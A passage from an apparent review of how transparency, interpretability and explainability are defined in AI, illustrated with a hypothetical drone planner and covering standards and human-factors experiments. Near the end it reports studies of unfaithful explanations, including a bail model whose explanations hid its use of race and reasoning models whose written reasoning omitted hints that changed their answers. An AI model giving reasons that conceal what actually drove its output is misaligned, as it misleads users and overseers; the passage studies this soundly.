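Verhagen and colleagues order their three classes so that each builds on the one before, so an understandable system is always interpretable as well. Doran and colleagues, whose earlier work influenced them, instead treat interpretability and comprehensibility as separate improvements on an opaque system. They call a system *opaque* if users can't see how it turns inputs into outputs, either because its owner keeps this secret or because inspecting the code gives no insight. Developers can make such a system *interpretable*, so that users can study and understand its mathematics, or *comprehensible*, by adding words or pictures to its output, though a comprehensible system can remain opaque.

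They compare the two kinds of system to a doctor talking to different people. With a patient, the doctor is like a comprehensible system, naming the main signs in the test results without explaining how the tests work. With a colleague, the doctor is like an interpretable system and can trace the steps from symptoms and results to the diagnosis.

Doran and colleagues argue that neither kind of system produces a full explanation, because users have to put the words or the mathematics together themselves and may reach different conclusions. Doran and colleagues reserve "truly explainable" for a system that does this reasoning itself. The drone planner would be comprehensible if it printed only "wind, open water, shore". It would come closer to being truly explainable if it combined those words with stored knowledge that drones use more power in strong wind and printed the resulting argument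 for plan B. Verhagen and colleagues would probably call the planner interpretable if it printed only those words, since its user would still have to work out how they are connected.

### One word with two meanings in the same paper

Verhagen and colleagues took the contrast between active and passive properties from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. That paper describes interpretability as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as an active one, which covers anything a model does to clarify its internal functions. But a few lines later, in a list of terms, it defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms". Verhagen and colleagues point out that this is inconsistent, because explaining is something a model does.

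The choice of definition would affect whether the drone planner counts as interpretable. Its network of two million weights makes no sense to an observer, so it isn't interpretable under the passive definition. If the developers added a program that wrote explanations, the planner and program together could count as interpretable under the active definition. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later return to the passive meaning, writing that a model's interpretability comes from its design.

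They also define explainability as the information a model provides so that a particular audience can easily follow how it works. They argue that both the choice of information and its clarity depend on the audience.

### Explainability as the user's understanding

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, almost reverse these meanings. They define explainability as the user's ability to understand the system's logic, and an *interpretation* as a representation of that logic. Verhagen and colleagues object that Rosenfeld and Richardson use "explainability" to mean understandability and "interpretability" to mean explainability.

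Rosenfeld and Richardson summarise their view in a formula:

E = I(L(R × F, T))

For the drone planner, R is the set of past missions, and F is the set of features recorded for each, such as flight time and wind. T is the result to predict, and L is the learning algorithm. I produces a representation of L's logic, such as a short sum or a list of important features. E is the explanation, described as the user's aim of understanding L.

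Rosenfeld and Richardson expect two users to obtain different values of E from one representation, but the formula as written has no term for the user. If a trainee and an expert see the same representation of the same planner, everything on the right-hand side is the same for both, so E should be the same too. For E to differ, the formula would need another term for what each user already knows, like the background knowledge in Sokol and Flach's formula.

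Their account is more helpful on faithfulness. They call an interpretation *explicit* if its intended user can understand it at once, and *faithful* if its logic is similar to the system's. A system is transparent only when the interpretation is both. The stand-in formula that agreed with the planner's network on 90 of 100 plans was explicit, but it ignored the batteries that caused many rejections, so it was not faithful enough to make the network transparent. They use *justification* for an argument that a decision is correct, such as "An experienced coastguard would also choose plan B." The argument need not be related to how the system reached the decision.

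### Explanation as a translation

Ciatto and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Verhagen and colleagues, define explaining an object X as producing a more interpretable object, X′, as when an engineer turns a neural network into a decision tree. They consider explaining objective because it doesn't depend on anyone's perceptions, whereas interpreting an object means giving it a subjective meaning. An object is interpretable to someone who can do this with little effort.

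This separation is hard to maintain. Whether X′ is more interpretable than X depends on who has to interpret them, and a large decision tree might be no easier for an operator to interpret than the network. An engineer can describe the translation steps without mentioning a user, but can't tell whether the result is an explanation without knowing who it is for.

Sanneman and Shah (2020) divide explanations by Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Explanations for perception cover what a system did, those for comprehension cover why it did it, and those for projection cover what it might do next. Verhagen and colleagues, who summarise this work, class information for perception as transparency and information for comprehension as explainability. Information for projection is transparency if the system only states its next action, and explainability if it also gives a reason.

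Chen and colleagues' SAT model has the same three levels, but they call the whole set transparency. So if the drone planner showed its recommendation, its reasons and the expected finishing time, Sanneman and Shah could call all three explanations, Chen and colleagues could call them transparency, and Verhagen and colleagues would call some explanations and others transparency.

### Structure and subject knowledge

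*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) draws a distinction that suits scientists better than operators. Interpretability is the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability is the ability to connect that interpretation with existing knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if its constant were 1, because the formula would have the same structure. To explain the law, physicists have to connect its parts with what they know about the world.

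The planner's short sum, 100 − 2t − 10w, subtracts 10 points for each windy crossing. Suppose the developers fitted the sum to new records and got 100 − 2t + 10w, which adds 10 points for each one. An operator could calculate the new sum just as easily, so it would be equally interpretable. But it would be hard to explain, because strong wind makes flying harder. It might become explainable if someone discovered that missing boats often drift into the windiest part of the lake.

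Gambhir and colleagues conclude that a model must be at least partly interpretable before anyone can explain it. Someone must identify what a part of the model does before connecting it with knowledge of the subject. In Rudin's usage, by contrast, "explainable" models are typically opaque ones that need a second model to explain them.

Some models are hard to classify. Gambhir and colleagues list AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a model that is neither interpretable nor explainable. But in a footnote they describe how its design uses the evolutionary history of proteins, and they count this as knowledge that helps to explain its predictions.

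Zhong defines interpretability as how well an observer can draw a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account for someone else. Because an observer may interpret data, a model or an explanation, Zhong defines a separate kind of interpretability for each. An analyst at the drone company could find the wind data interpretable but not the network. The analyst might still use the results of a post hoc method to write a short explanation for the operator, and the interpretability of that explanation depends on how well the operator can understand it. Calling the planner "interpretable" is therefore incomplete unless one specifies whether the data, the model or the explanation is meant.

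### One planner under four frameworks

The table below applies four of these frameworks to different versions of the drone planner. It assumes that the line about wind is true and that the penalties in the short sum match what search crews know about wind and flight time.

| Version of the planner | Verhagen and colleagues | Doran and colleagues | Rosenfeld and Richardson | Gambhir and colleagues |
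|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, with only "plan B" on the screen | Interpretable | Opaque | Not interpretable | Not interpretable |
| Neural network, with a post hoc line: "plan B avoids strong wind" | Understandable | Comprehensible but not interpretable | Interpretable but not transparent | Partly interpretable and explainable |
| Short sum, with only "plan B" on the screen | Interpretable | Interpretable to the developers, opaque to the operator | Transparent to the developers, not to the operator | Interpretable and explainable |
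| Short sum, with each plan's penalties on the screen | Understandable | Interpretable | Interpretable and transparent | Interpretable and explainable |

Under Verhagen and colleagues' definition, the network that displays only "plan B" is interpretable because it discloses a decision, as the robot does when it proposes searching the kitchen. They treat interpretability as a matter of degree and would presumably rate this network low. For Doran and colleagues, the same network is the standard example of an opaque system. If a contract called for an "interpretable planner", the buyer and supplier could therefore disagree about whether this network qualified.

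Much of the disagreement is about whether a word names an active or a passive property. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if people can understand it as it stands, so the short sum is transparent even if nobody displays it. Verhagen and colleagues call a system transparent if it discloses information, so a sum that stays on the developers' computers does not make the system any more transparent to the operator.

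The frameworks also differ on whether a property is objective or depends on the person. In Doran and colleagues' framework, a system's class can depend on who is using it, whereas Gambhir and colleagues treat interpretability mainly as a feature of a model's mathematical form. Verhagen and colleagues try to define transparency and explainability without reference to the user, but they define transparency as disclosing "relevant" information and explainability as making information easier for users to understand. Engineers can't decide what is relevant or easy to understand without some idea of the user.

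Some definitions concern the model and others a particular output. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) adopts definitions by Combi and colleagues in which interpretability concerns the cause of a decision and understandability concerns how the system works. If a doctor in an intensive care unit learns which of a patient's measurements raised a risk score, the result is interpretable. To understand the system, the doctor would need to know how it combines those measurements with written notes. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for knowledge of how a system works, which is close to Combi and colleagues' "understandability".

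A model made of readable parts can still lack an explanation. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) survey programs that reason with symbols and rules, including planners, and argue that modern ones can hardly be called explainable "just by virtue of being symbolic". They note that early expert systems could list the rules behind a conclusion but gave users little information about their goals and overall strategy. A drone planner that printed 300 correct rules for plan B might also leave users without that information.

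### NIST's what, how and why

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), distinguishes three terms. Transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

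A record that the drone planner scored plan A at 56 and plan B at 64 would provide transparency. A description of how the planner calculates scores would provide explainability. Interpretability would require the operator to know why plan B did better and what a score of 64 means in practice. An operator who knows every step of the calculation might still not know whether 64 is good enough to launch the drones.

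Verhagen and colleagues put both "how" and "why" under explainability, so NIST's interpretability covers much of what they would call explanation. NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, which resembles what Rosenfeld and Richardson call interpretation.

NIST sets no pass mark for any of these properties. A provider following the framework would document what information is available to the people who interact with the system, describe how it works in terms suited to their roles and skills, and communicate the reasons for particular recommendations. NIST's accompanying guidance also includes questions for organisations, such as whether they have tested that their user interfaces work as intended. NIST is revising the framework, so the definitions may change.

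### ISO/IEC terminology

In September 2025, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability (ISO, 2025). Its introduction acknowledges that the field uses terms inconsistently. Because regulations may use any of these terms, the specification adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term and describes methods that could help companies comply whichever term a regulator has chosen.

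It defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A system can qualify without producing explanations, because an audience may also interpret the system by examining it directly. The planner's short sum could therefore be explainable to its developers without any added explanation.

ISO's draft of March 2025 contains more of these terms. It takes its definition of transparency from a 2022 standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which calls a system transparent if relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about it. That information can include the system's performance, limitations, design choices and data sources. A leaflet stating that the planner works well on lakes but has never flown over rivers would contribute to transparency, but it wouldn't give the reasons for choosing plan B.

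The draft uses "intrinsic interpretability" for a model whose structure or content holds its decision process in an intelligible form. Access to the model isn't enough, and according to a note, millions of parameters don't usually count as intelligible. Publishing the weights of the planner's network would not make the network interpretable by this definition.

The draft also divides reasons into rationales and justifications. A *rationale* identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a *justification* gives enough information to reach the same decision, whether or not the system used that information. Either can count as a reason, so a planner might satisfy the definition of explainability with a good argument for plan B that was unrelated to its scores. A buyer who wants faithful explanations would therefore need to ask for rationales.

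To support a claim that the planner is explainable, its provider would have to name an audience and show that its members could comprehend the reasons for the planner's behaviour. The draft offers one relevant measure, *behavioural accuracy*, which concerns how well the outcomes an explanation suggests match the system's decisions. The stand-in formula would score 90 per cent on the 100 plans even though it gives the wrong reason for some of them, so the provider would need other evidence that its reasons were rationales.

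### IEEE 7001's levels

IEEE 7001, the engineering association IEEE's 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 rather than a single threshold. It defines these levels separately for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system can reach a high level for one group and a low level for another.

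For users, level 1 requires information such as a manual with examples of how the system behaves, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, users can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief answer. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs.

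The planner's provider would therefore have to state the level it claims for each group and supply evidence. To claim level 4 for operators, it could show that an operator can ask what the planner would recommend if the wind dropped. That feature wouldn't help someone investigating a failed search, who would need records of what the planner had done.

The standard treats explanations as part of transparency, whereas Verhagen and colleagues separate the two. A higher level of transparency isn't always better for the user. Miller objects that operators can't follow everything their automation does, and this objection would apply strongly to continuous explanations during a half-minute decision.

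### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). Deployers are the organisations or people who use a system in their work. The Act's high-risk uses include dispatching emergency services, so the drone planner might qualify if a coastguard used it to send out rescue drones.

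Providers don't have to meet this duty yet. The European Commission's *Article 13* shows the text as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law.

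Once Article 13 applies, providers will have to supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, among other things. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers from aai-institute, identifies parts of the article where explainability techniques can help, including provisions on information that explains a system's output. But Article 13 doesn't require an inspectable model or a particular method of explanation.

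For the planner, the instructions might state what a score of 64 means, how often recommendations with such scores succeed, and that an old wind reading can make them unreliable. Whether the provider must also explain why the planner recommended plan B over plan A depends on what "interpret" means. If it has NIST's meaning, deployers need to know why the planner made its recommendation and what the recommendation means for them. If it requires only knowing what the score stands for, the instructions might be enough.

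The Act's introductory recitals suggest a broader purpose. *Recital 72*, as reproduced by Mishcon, calls for high-risk systems that enable deployers "to understand how the AI system works" and what its strengths and limitations are. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't normally create duties on their own, so a provider couldn't safely ignore this wording or treat it as a precise requirement.

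Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, complain that the Act uses transparency, explainability and interpretability interchangeably, which they think creates a risk of liability and could deter investment. They propose their own definitions but give two for interpretability. One is about whether people can readily understand a model, and the other is about how well subject experts can understand its outputs. A law that adopted both would have the same problem as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' list of terms.

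In *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024) argue that "explainability" implies that users judge whether they understand a decision, whereas "transparency" sounds like a physical property that an engineer could measure without asking anyone. They doubt that legislators intended only this technical meaning, since the Act also requires human oversight. The wording of Article 13 supports them, because it makes the required degree of transparency depend on whether deployers can interpret and use the output. A provider could check its instructions against a list of required contents, but to show that the instructions work, it would also need to test whether a coastguard's staff can use them to decide when to accept plan B.

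## Experiments that test whether the properties come apart

Many of the definitions above are based on the assumptions that telling people more about a system helps them understand it, and that understanding it helps them make better decisions with it. Researchers have tested both assumptions by changing what a system discloses and measuring what people know or do as a result. The evidence that two properties differ in practice is strongest when one rises and the other falls.

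### Adding reasons and uncertainty to a display

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) ran one of the main experiments on the SAT model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. College students acted as operators of unmanned vehicles defending a base. For each mission, an agent proposed two plans and recommended one. In three of the eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because the agent had not taken into account outside information, such as a commander's intentions.

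Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The basic display showed only the plans. A fuller one added the agent's reasons, such as the speed of each vehicle. The fullest also showed the agent's uncertainty, for example about how fog would affect speed.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that students who saw the reasons accepted 87 per cent of the correct recommendations, 11 points more than with the basic display. Also showing the uncertainty raised this by only 2 more points. Correct rejections, however, rose by 12 per cent with the reasons and by another 14 per cent with the uncertainty, according to figures the National Academies quote from the original paper. Neither workload nor response time increased.

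The information about uncertainty probably helped mainly with rejections because it gave the students something specific to check. Someone who reads that the effect of fog is uncertain can look for a message about fog. But Mercado and colleagues measured decisions, so their results don't show whether the students understood the agent better or only got better at finding faults in its plans.

In a related experiment that tested comprehension more directly, participants monitored a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers, and answered questions about what it was doing and would do next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that they understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display showed projected outcomes as well as the robot's reasons. The effects were modest, with the choice of display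 accounting for about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement.

### Disclosure that fails to help

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The first two studied automation of individual components, such as controllers and interlocks (which block unsafe actions). The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and crews also received spoken reports.

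Van de Merwe and colleagues report that these displays led to faster responses to faults, better detection of deviations and lower perceived workload. In the second experiment, the crews also rated their situation awareness higher, but only when the spoken reports covered why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out whole procedures, including starting the plant from cold. Separate displays listed its past and current activities, the actions still to come and any alerts. Crews with these displays detected fewer deviations and checked information less often than crews who had to work out the plant's condition from its ordinary readings, and they scored no better on a measure of their overview of the process.

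Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn designers not to assume that the benefits extend from components to agents. Their experiments can't show why the benefits disappeared, because both the automation and the displays differed. Much of the component information appeared beside equipment the operators were already watching, whereas the agent information was on extra screens. An operator reading about the agent's next step may miss a falling pressure elsewhere.

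A reason can also fail to help because people are too busy to use it. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, recruited 128 people online and excluded two for inattention. Participants moved their own ship around a screen to find out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. After several moves, an aid highlighted the most likely suspect. Half of the participants also saw a written reason for the choice, based on the suspect ship's recent movements. The reason had little effect on any aspect of performance. To use it, participants would have had to read it while keeping track of seven moving ships, including their own.

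More disclosure can even make decisions worse. In one study, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks, and an agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason ("Dense fog ahead"), and others saw the reason and how old that information was ("1 hour"). Participants given the reason without its age chose better routes than those given only the recommendation, and were less complacent (less inclined to accept recommendations uncritically). Adding the age eliminated both improvements.

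The age of a fog report is relevant because fog may clear within an hour, but participants had to work out what the age implied, and the researchers suspect that they found it ambiguous. Participants who saw no reason and those who saw the most information both reported more trust than those who performed best. In a second experiment, which also gave participants information about the alternative route, adding reasons helped little and seemed to worsen the performance of people prone to complacency.

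The separation between disclosure and comprehension is the best supported, both by these experiments and by the finding that 24 army aviators had worse comprehension with a fuller display. The experiments cover several kinds of task and include professional operators. Performance fell in some of them, so insensitive tests alone can't explain the result.

### A confidence score that changed little

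In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested whether showing a system's confidence in its own advice helps its users. Fifty-six psychology students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an imperfect aid, and half of them saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. Those who saw the score followed 75.3 per cent of the recommendations to turn, while the others followed 72.2 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The score did not make their manoeuvres safer either.

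The confidence scores may partly explain this. The researchers made the aid less reliable on harder problems and lowered its scores too, but the scores varied much less than the reliability did.

| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence shown | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 7 of 12 |

A student who took the scores literally would have expected about a fifth of the recommendations on easy problems to be wrong, but none were. The experiment is therefore better evidence against this scale than against disclosing confidence in general. However, disclosing confidence also failed to help in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Telling people whether an aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not make their use of it more accurate, whereas a fuller display of its reasoning did.

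The statements of uncertainty in Mercado and colleagues' experiment may have worked better because they gave the reason for the uncertainty. If the drone planner's screen showed "68% confident", the operator would know to be careful but not what to check, whereas with "Wind reading two hours old" the operator would know to check the weather report.

In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues explained to 72 students before the task that the aid took account of the rule that a ship giving way should normally turn right and pass behind the other. When the aid correctly recommended turning left, contrary to this rule, the students followed it 61 per cent of the time. The researchers compare this with 48 per cent in an earlier study, in which the aid ignored the rule, and attribute the increase to transparency.

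This comparison is weak because the aid's method had changed along with the instructions, so the students may have responded to better advice. Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for left turns in the earlier study is 63 per cent, perhaps for a different set of trials. If that is the right comparison, there was no increase.

### Different information at the same level

Results on the SAT model are hard to combine because researchers have included different information in its levels. Bhaskara compared several of the experiments described above and listed what each display showed in addition to the agent's reasons.

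| Experiment | Information added after the reasons | Result of the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues' base defence task | What the agent was unsure of | Many more correct rejections, hardly any more correct acceptances |
| A replication with a revised display | Projected success of each plan, then uncertainty | Best performance with everything shown, but slower responses |
| The squad's supply robot | Projected outcomes, then uncertainty | Better comprehension and prediction with outcomes, no further gain with uncertainty |
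| RoboLeader, first experiment | The age of the report | Worse choices and more complacency |

"High transparency" helped in one experiment and did harm in another, but the displays had added different information. There is no reason to expect knowing how long the batteries will last to have the same effect as knowing how old a weather report is. A designer who read only that "high transparency" had opposite effects would probably conclude that the evidence was contradictory.

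Skraaning and colleagues, in the report that also analysed the 737 MAX accidents, found such inconsistencies even within single displays, where information assigned to one level appeared at another. They also wanted more experiments to include a baseline display without the SAT information. They judged it "premature to accept SAT as either verified or validated". They considered the results strongest for task performance and trust, and the findings on situation awareness few and weak.

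Another difficulty is that the experiments nearly always add information in the same order. All 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used cumulative designs, in which each fuller display kept everything from the simpler ones. If the drone operator did better after the planner added projected battery levels to its reasons, the projections alone might have been enough. To find out, an experimenter would need to test a display with projections but no reasons. This matters especially for the SAT model, because the model allows designers to leave levels out.

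### What the experiments show on average

Van de Merwe and colleagues found that more transparent displays tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload, mainly when people were responding to an agent's proposals or supervising it. But only nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness, and some of those found no effect. Twelve studies used people without expertise in the work, typically students or members of the public, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

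Two meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of several studies, reached different conclusions. The more favourable one, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, according to Pharmer and colleagues. A large effect is conventionally about 0.8 standard deviations, which would make the average person with a transparent system more accurate than about 79 per cent of people with a less transparent one.

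In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect. If ten studies test very different displays and get very different results, the average may be too uncertain to distinguish from zero even if some displays work well.

Disclosure can also help on average and still fail in some studies. Wickens co-wrote both the favourable meta-analysis and two of the papers in which disclosure did little. A few clear failures are enough to show that disclosure can occur without good performance. The average is more useful to a designer choosing a display, if the studies behind it resemble the designer's own case.

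### Knowing whether the advice is sound

Most of these experiments don't show whether a participant who accepted good advice knew that it was good. To find out, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, asked for two answers. For each of 120 missions, their 193 participants had a minute to choose between two unmanned vehicles, and they also had to decide whether the aid had used accurate information. Accepting the advice counted as correct only if both answers were right.

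The aid could ignore a hazard or miscalculate its effect. For example, a storm on one vehicle's route might add 14 minutes to its journey while the aid added only 10. One display showed the aid's final figure for the journey. A more transparent one also showed the 10 minutes, so a participant could compare it with the 14 on the map and spot the mistake.

People made faster and more accurate decisions with the more transparent display, and their workload was lower. The display therefore seems to have helped them understand the particular recommendation as well as make better choices. Disclosure can help people understand a system when it lets them compare the system's working with facts they can check.

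Gegoff and colleagues also varied how reliable the aid was. When it was 65 per cent reliable, people with the less transparent display rejected too much good advice, and the fuller display removed this problem. When it was 90 per cent reliable, people tended to accept its occasional bad advice, even with the fuller display. The researchers suggest that people check a reliable system less. If so, they may miss a mistake that the display shows.

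Telling people to check a display may not be enough to improve how they use advice. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants in a similar task used advice better when they had a more transparent display. When their trust seemed inappropriate, some also received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully, but this did not make their use of the advice more accurate.

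### Good use without an explanation

People can also use a system well when it discloses little. In Patton and colleagues' experiment with the hostile ships, the aid improved participants' speed and accuracy about equally whether or not it gave a reason. In earlier experiments without an aid, people had found the right ship and identified its behaviour only about half the time. Because the aid was much better at the task than the participants were, they could benefit simply by following it.

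People can follow a system's correct recommendations more often than its wrong ones, even when they aren't told how confident it is. In Pharmer and colleagues' experiment, students who saw no confidence score followed 74.5 per cent of the correct recommendations to turn but only 51.3 per cent of the wrong ones. They could see both ships and judge for themselves which way to turn. They also knew which factors the system considered, so the experiment doesn't show that people can do this when they are told nothing about the system.

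In both experiments, people may have understood the task but not the automation. The same applies to the drone operator who checks plan B on a map. It is harder to show that people can understand the automation itself without disclosure. The evidence for this here comes mostly from Kessel and Wickens's 1982 experiment, in which people who had learned by steering became the better monitors.

### Understanding a model but missing its mistakes

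The experiments on displays mostly changed what a person could see of an automated agent. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested the property that matters most to Rudin, which is that a model is simple enough for people to follow. Across several experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model.

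The model used either two features of the apartment or eight. Some participants saw the model's calculation, including the weight of each feature, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The two models gave practically the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the number of features or from seeing the calculation. Participants guessed what the model would predict, then gave their own estimate of the price after seeing the prediction.

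As expected, participants who could see how the two-feature model calculated its predictions were better at guessing them. This tested comprehension directly, because participants had to guess the model's predictions rather than say whether they understood it. But they did not follow the predictions more closely than other participants when doing so would have helped.

The researchers also included unusual apartments for which the model made large mistakes, such as a small apartment with many bathrooms. People who could see the model's calculation were less likely to notice and correct these mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The difference disappeared when the researchers drew attention to the unusual features.

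The drone planner's short sum could cause the same problem. An operator might check that 100 − 36 is 64 and overlook that plan B goes nowhere near the place where a witness saw the boat. The sum doesn't include witness reports. An operator who saw only the letter B might have spent the half-minute looking at the map.

This experiment gives strong evidence that people can understand a model and still make poor decisions with it, because it had a large sample and measured comprehension and decision quality separately in the same people. It is weaker evidence against inspectable models, because the participants were members of the public making quick estimates, whereas Rudin's main argument is that experts who can read a model will find its faults during development.

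*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied people making decisions with help from an AI system. Some could question the system about its advice in a conversation, while others used a dashboard of explanations. The conversation group reported better understanding and trusted the system more, but both groups relied on it too much.

That study shows how to measure reliance without confusing it with agreement. If the drone operator already prefers plan B and the planner recommends it, we can't tell from the operator's choice whether they relied on the planner. The researchers therefore also looked at cases in which a person's first choice differed from the advice. They measured how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right resisted bad advice. Someone who always switches would score perfectly on the first measure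 and zero on the second.

### Feeling informed

Many studies ask people whether they understand a system instead of testing their understanding. The two methods can give different results even in the same experiment. In one that Van de Merwe and colleagues describe, a more transparent display improved scores on a situation awareness test, in which people answered questions while the task was interrupted, but didn't improve their ratings of their own awareness on a questionnaire. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

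This limits what we can learn from studies such as *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), in which a language model wrote explanations of charts meant to explain an AI system's decisions. Users given these explanations reported better understanding and more trust, and the increase in trust appeared to come through the increase in reported understanding. The result shows that people felt better informed, but they would have given the same ratings to fluent, incorrect explanations if they had not noticed the errors.

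*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) distinguishes the ability to interpret an explanation correctly from the ability to interpret the model's behaviour correctly. A questionnaire can easily merge the two. An operator who perfectly understands an unfaithful explanation has only the first ability.

Some questionnaires ask about several properties separately, as the Subjective Information Processing Awareness Scale does for transparency, understandability and predictability. Researchers can use factor analysis, which identifies groups of answers that rise and fall together, to find out whether users distinguish between the properties. If 200 operators rate the drone planner, and those who call it transparent nearly always call it predictable too, the analysis will produce one factor for both.

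People who like a system tend to rate everything about it highly, so their ratings could form a single factor even if the properties differ. Three factors would show that users have three separate impressions of the system, which may be inaccurate. To test the properties themselves, researchers would have to compare the ratings with what the system discloses and how well its users can answer questions about it.

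Trust is also a poor predictor of behaviour. In the experiment with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between how much people said they trusted the aid and how often they followed it. Squaring this gives about 0.2, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in compliance.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

People may rate an empty explanation as highly as a real one if they judge it by how well informed it makes them feel. The National Academies cite two experiments on this from 2019. In one, by Eiband and others, 30 people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice. Some received real explanations, some received none, and some received "placebic" explanations, which were worded like reasons but contained no useful information. The placebic explanations produced similar levels of trust to the real ones.

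The equivalent for the drone planner would be "Plan B is recommended because it achieved the best result in our analysis." The sentence contains "because", but the operator already knew that the planner had ranked plan B highest.

In the other experiment, by Nourani and others, 60 participants used a system that classified images and highlighted the parts of each image that supposedly mattered. Participants underestimated the system's accuracy when the highlighting made no sense to them, so the study is a less clear example of false reassurance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites it as showing that meaningless explanations can make it harder for people to judge how well a system performs. An explanation that sounds reasonable may therefore raise trust without informing anyone, and one that looks absurd may lower it, regardless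 of how well the system performs.

The same survey describes research in which explanations in the form of rules or examples made people rely more on an AI system's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. It also describes an experiment in which explanations of single predictions did not significantly improve people's performance beyond what they achieved with the system's confidence scores.

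However, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, concludes that explanations don't always increase trust. The finding that they can increase trust without improving judgement is fairly well supported, since several groups have found it with different systems. The finding about wholly empty explanations depends much more on the small study by Eiband and others.

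### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can also contain plenty of information and still be unfaithful to the model. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such explanations could mislead people. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and produced several explanations that closely matched its outputs. Some mentioned race or gender, while others relied on related features that seemed more acceptable, such as a defendant's record. Participants with a background in law were much more willing to trust the model when they saw explanations with the more acceptable features.

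The experiment supports Rudin's warning that a stand-in can reproduce a model's outputs using different information. It also shows that knowing the subject does little to protect people from unfaithful explanations, because an expert in law can judge whether a reason is good but not whether the model used it. Experiments that both vary faithfulness and measure trust are much rarer than experiments on persuasion alone, so the evidence for this part of the argument comes largely from one study.

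Researchers have tested the faithfulness of language models more often, because they can do it without human participants. In 2025, a team at Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The team gave each model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer C. If the model changed its answer to C, the hint had probably caused the change, so the team checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

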